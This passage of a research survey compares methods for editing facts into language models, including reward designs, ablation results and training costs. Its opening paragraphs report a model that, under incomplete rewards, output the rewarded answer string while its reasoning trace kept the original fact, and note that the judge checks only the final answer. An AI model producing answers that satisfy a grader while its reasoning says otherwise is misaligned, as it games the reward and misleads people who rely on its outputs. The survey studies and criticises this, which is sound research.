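EtCon provides more direct evidence from a CounterFact edit that makes the football coach Fernando Santos a citizen of the United States. Without the consistency term in the reward, the model reasoned at length that he was Portuguese, answered "United States of America", and then added a correction saying Portugal. Without the cleanliness term, it again concluded in its trace that he was Portuguese, but gave both countries as its answer. The model had learned to produce the string that earned the reward, but it still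 used the original fact throughout its reasoning.

The next table shows how much these terms mattered for CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B.

| Reward | Edited question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 67.1% | 53.4% |
| Without cleanliness | 56.1% | 22.4% |
| Without consistency | 51.6% | 27.2% |

Performance dropped most on paraphrases, as expected if the model had attached the new answer to particular questions. Li and colleagues don't report how often the trace supports the answer under the complete reward. Their judge only compares the last marked answer with the new one, so a trace that supports Portugal but ends cleanly with "United States" could still pass. EtCon's 88.6% on a reasoning model has the same weakness.

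*Reason-KE++* rewards the steps as well. The model first learns from examples to acknowledge the new facts, split the question into sub-questions and answer them in turn. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{process}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{outcome}}$$

or −1 if the output breaks the required format. The outcome score measures the overlap between the final answer and the correct one. The process score has three parts: whether the number of sub-questions is right, how similar they are to the reference sub-questions, and what share of their answers is correct. In the NASA example, the last part would penalize "Houston" even if the model went on to guess the right final answer.

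Average accuracy was 95.5%, up from 90.2% with Reason-KE. The largest gain, from 85.2% to 95.3%, was on three-step questions at the middle level of distraction.

These rewards require a reference chain for every training question. MQuAKE supplies these chains, but most real questions do not come with one. Like Hop-Acc, the rewards also favour one route to the answer, so they could penalize a reasoning model for taking a valid detour or going back to check a step.

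Correct sub-answers don't prove that the final answer depends on them. To test this, researchers could change one sub-answer in a finished chain, for example from Rome to Madrid, and let the model continue from there. A model that used the chain would change its final answer from Italian to Spanish.

### What each method needs

The main practical difference between these methods is where they keep the new fact. EtCon and CODE store it in the weights, so the edited model needs nothing extra when a user asks a question. The other methods need a stored list of edits and a way to put the right ones into the prompt or the chain, as SCR and CRANE do.

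| Method | At inference | Training | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EtCon | Edited model alone | About 6 seconds per edit, then reinforcement learning at roughly 15 steps an hour | Two ordinary models and one reasoning model |
| CODE | Edited model alone | 569 seconds for a single edit, 55 per edit in a batch of 90, plus an article for each | Two ordinary models |
| EditCoT | Retriever, original model and editor, 3.65 rounds on average | A few hundred examples, once | Ordinary models, including GPT-4o |
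| DecKER | Retriever, several sampled plans, then one blank at a time | None | Three ordinary models |
| Reason-KE | New facts in the prompt, one pass | About two hours on four A100 processors, once | Two ordinary models |
| Reason-KE++ | New facts in the prompt, one pass | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, once | Ordinary models |

EtCon's second stage processes all the edits together. At 15 steps an hour, the full 100 steps would take six to seven hours for 1,000 edits, or about 24 seconds per edit, apparently on eight H800 processors. CODE's times are for a single RTX 4090, a much cheaper card. Both methods need further training whenever facts change, while methods with an external store only need a new entry.

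We can't rank the methods by their multi-hop scores. EtCon's model had received 1,000 edits in sequence, CODE's counterfactual results apparently come from separate edits, and Reason-KE's model had the necessary facts in its prompt. Reason-KE's 90.2% therefore measures how well a model applies facts it can read, not whether it would recall them on its own.

Nobody has tested CODE, EditCoT, DecKER or either version of Reason-KE by editing a model that already reasoned at length. Reason-KE trains an ordinary model on chains from DeepSeek-R1, but these are short and follow a fixed pattern. CODE's student model wrote at most 180 tokens per response during training, which left little room for doubting the new fact, looking for related facts and returning to the original. EtCon allowed about 2,000 tokens. Its loss and rewards could apply to longer traces, but every extra token slows training, and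 in a longer trace a single score at the end makes it harder to tell which step brought the original fact back.
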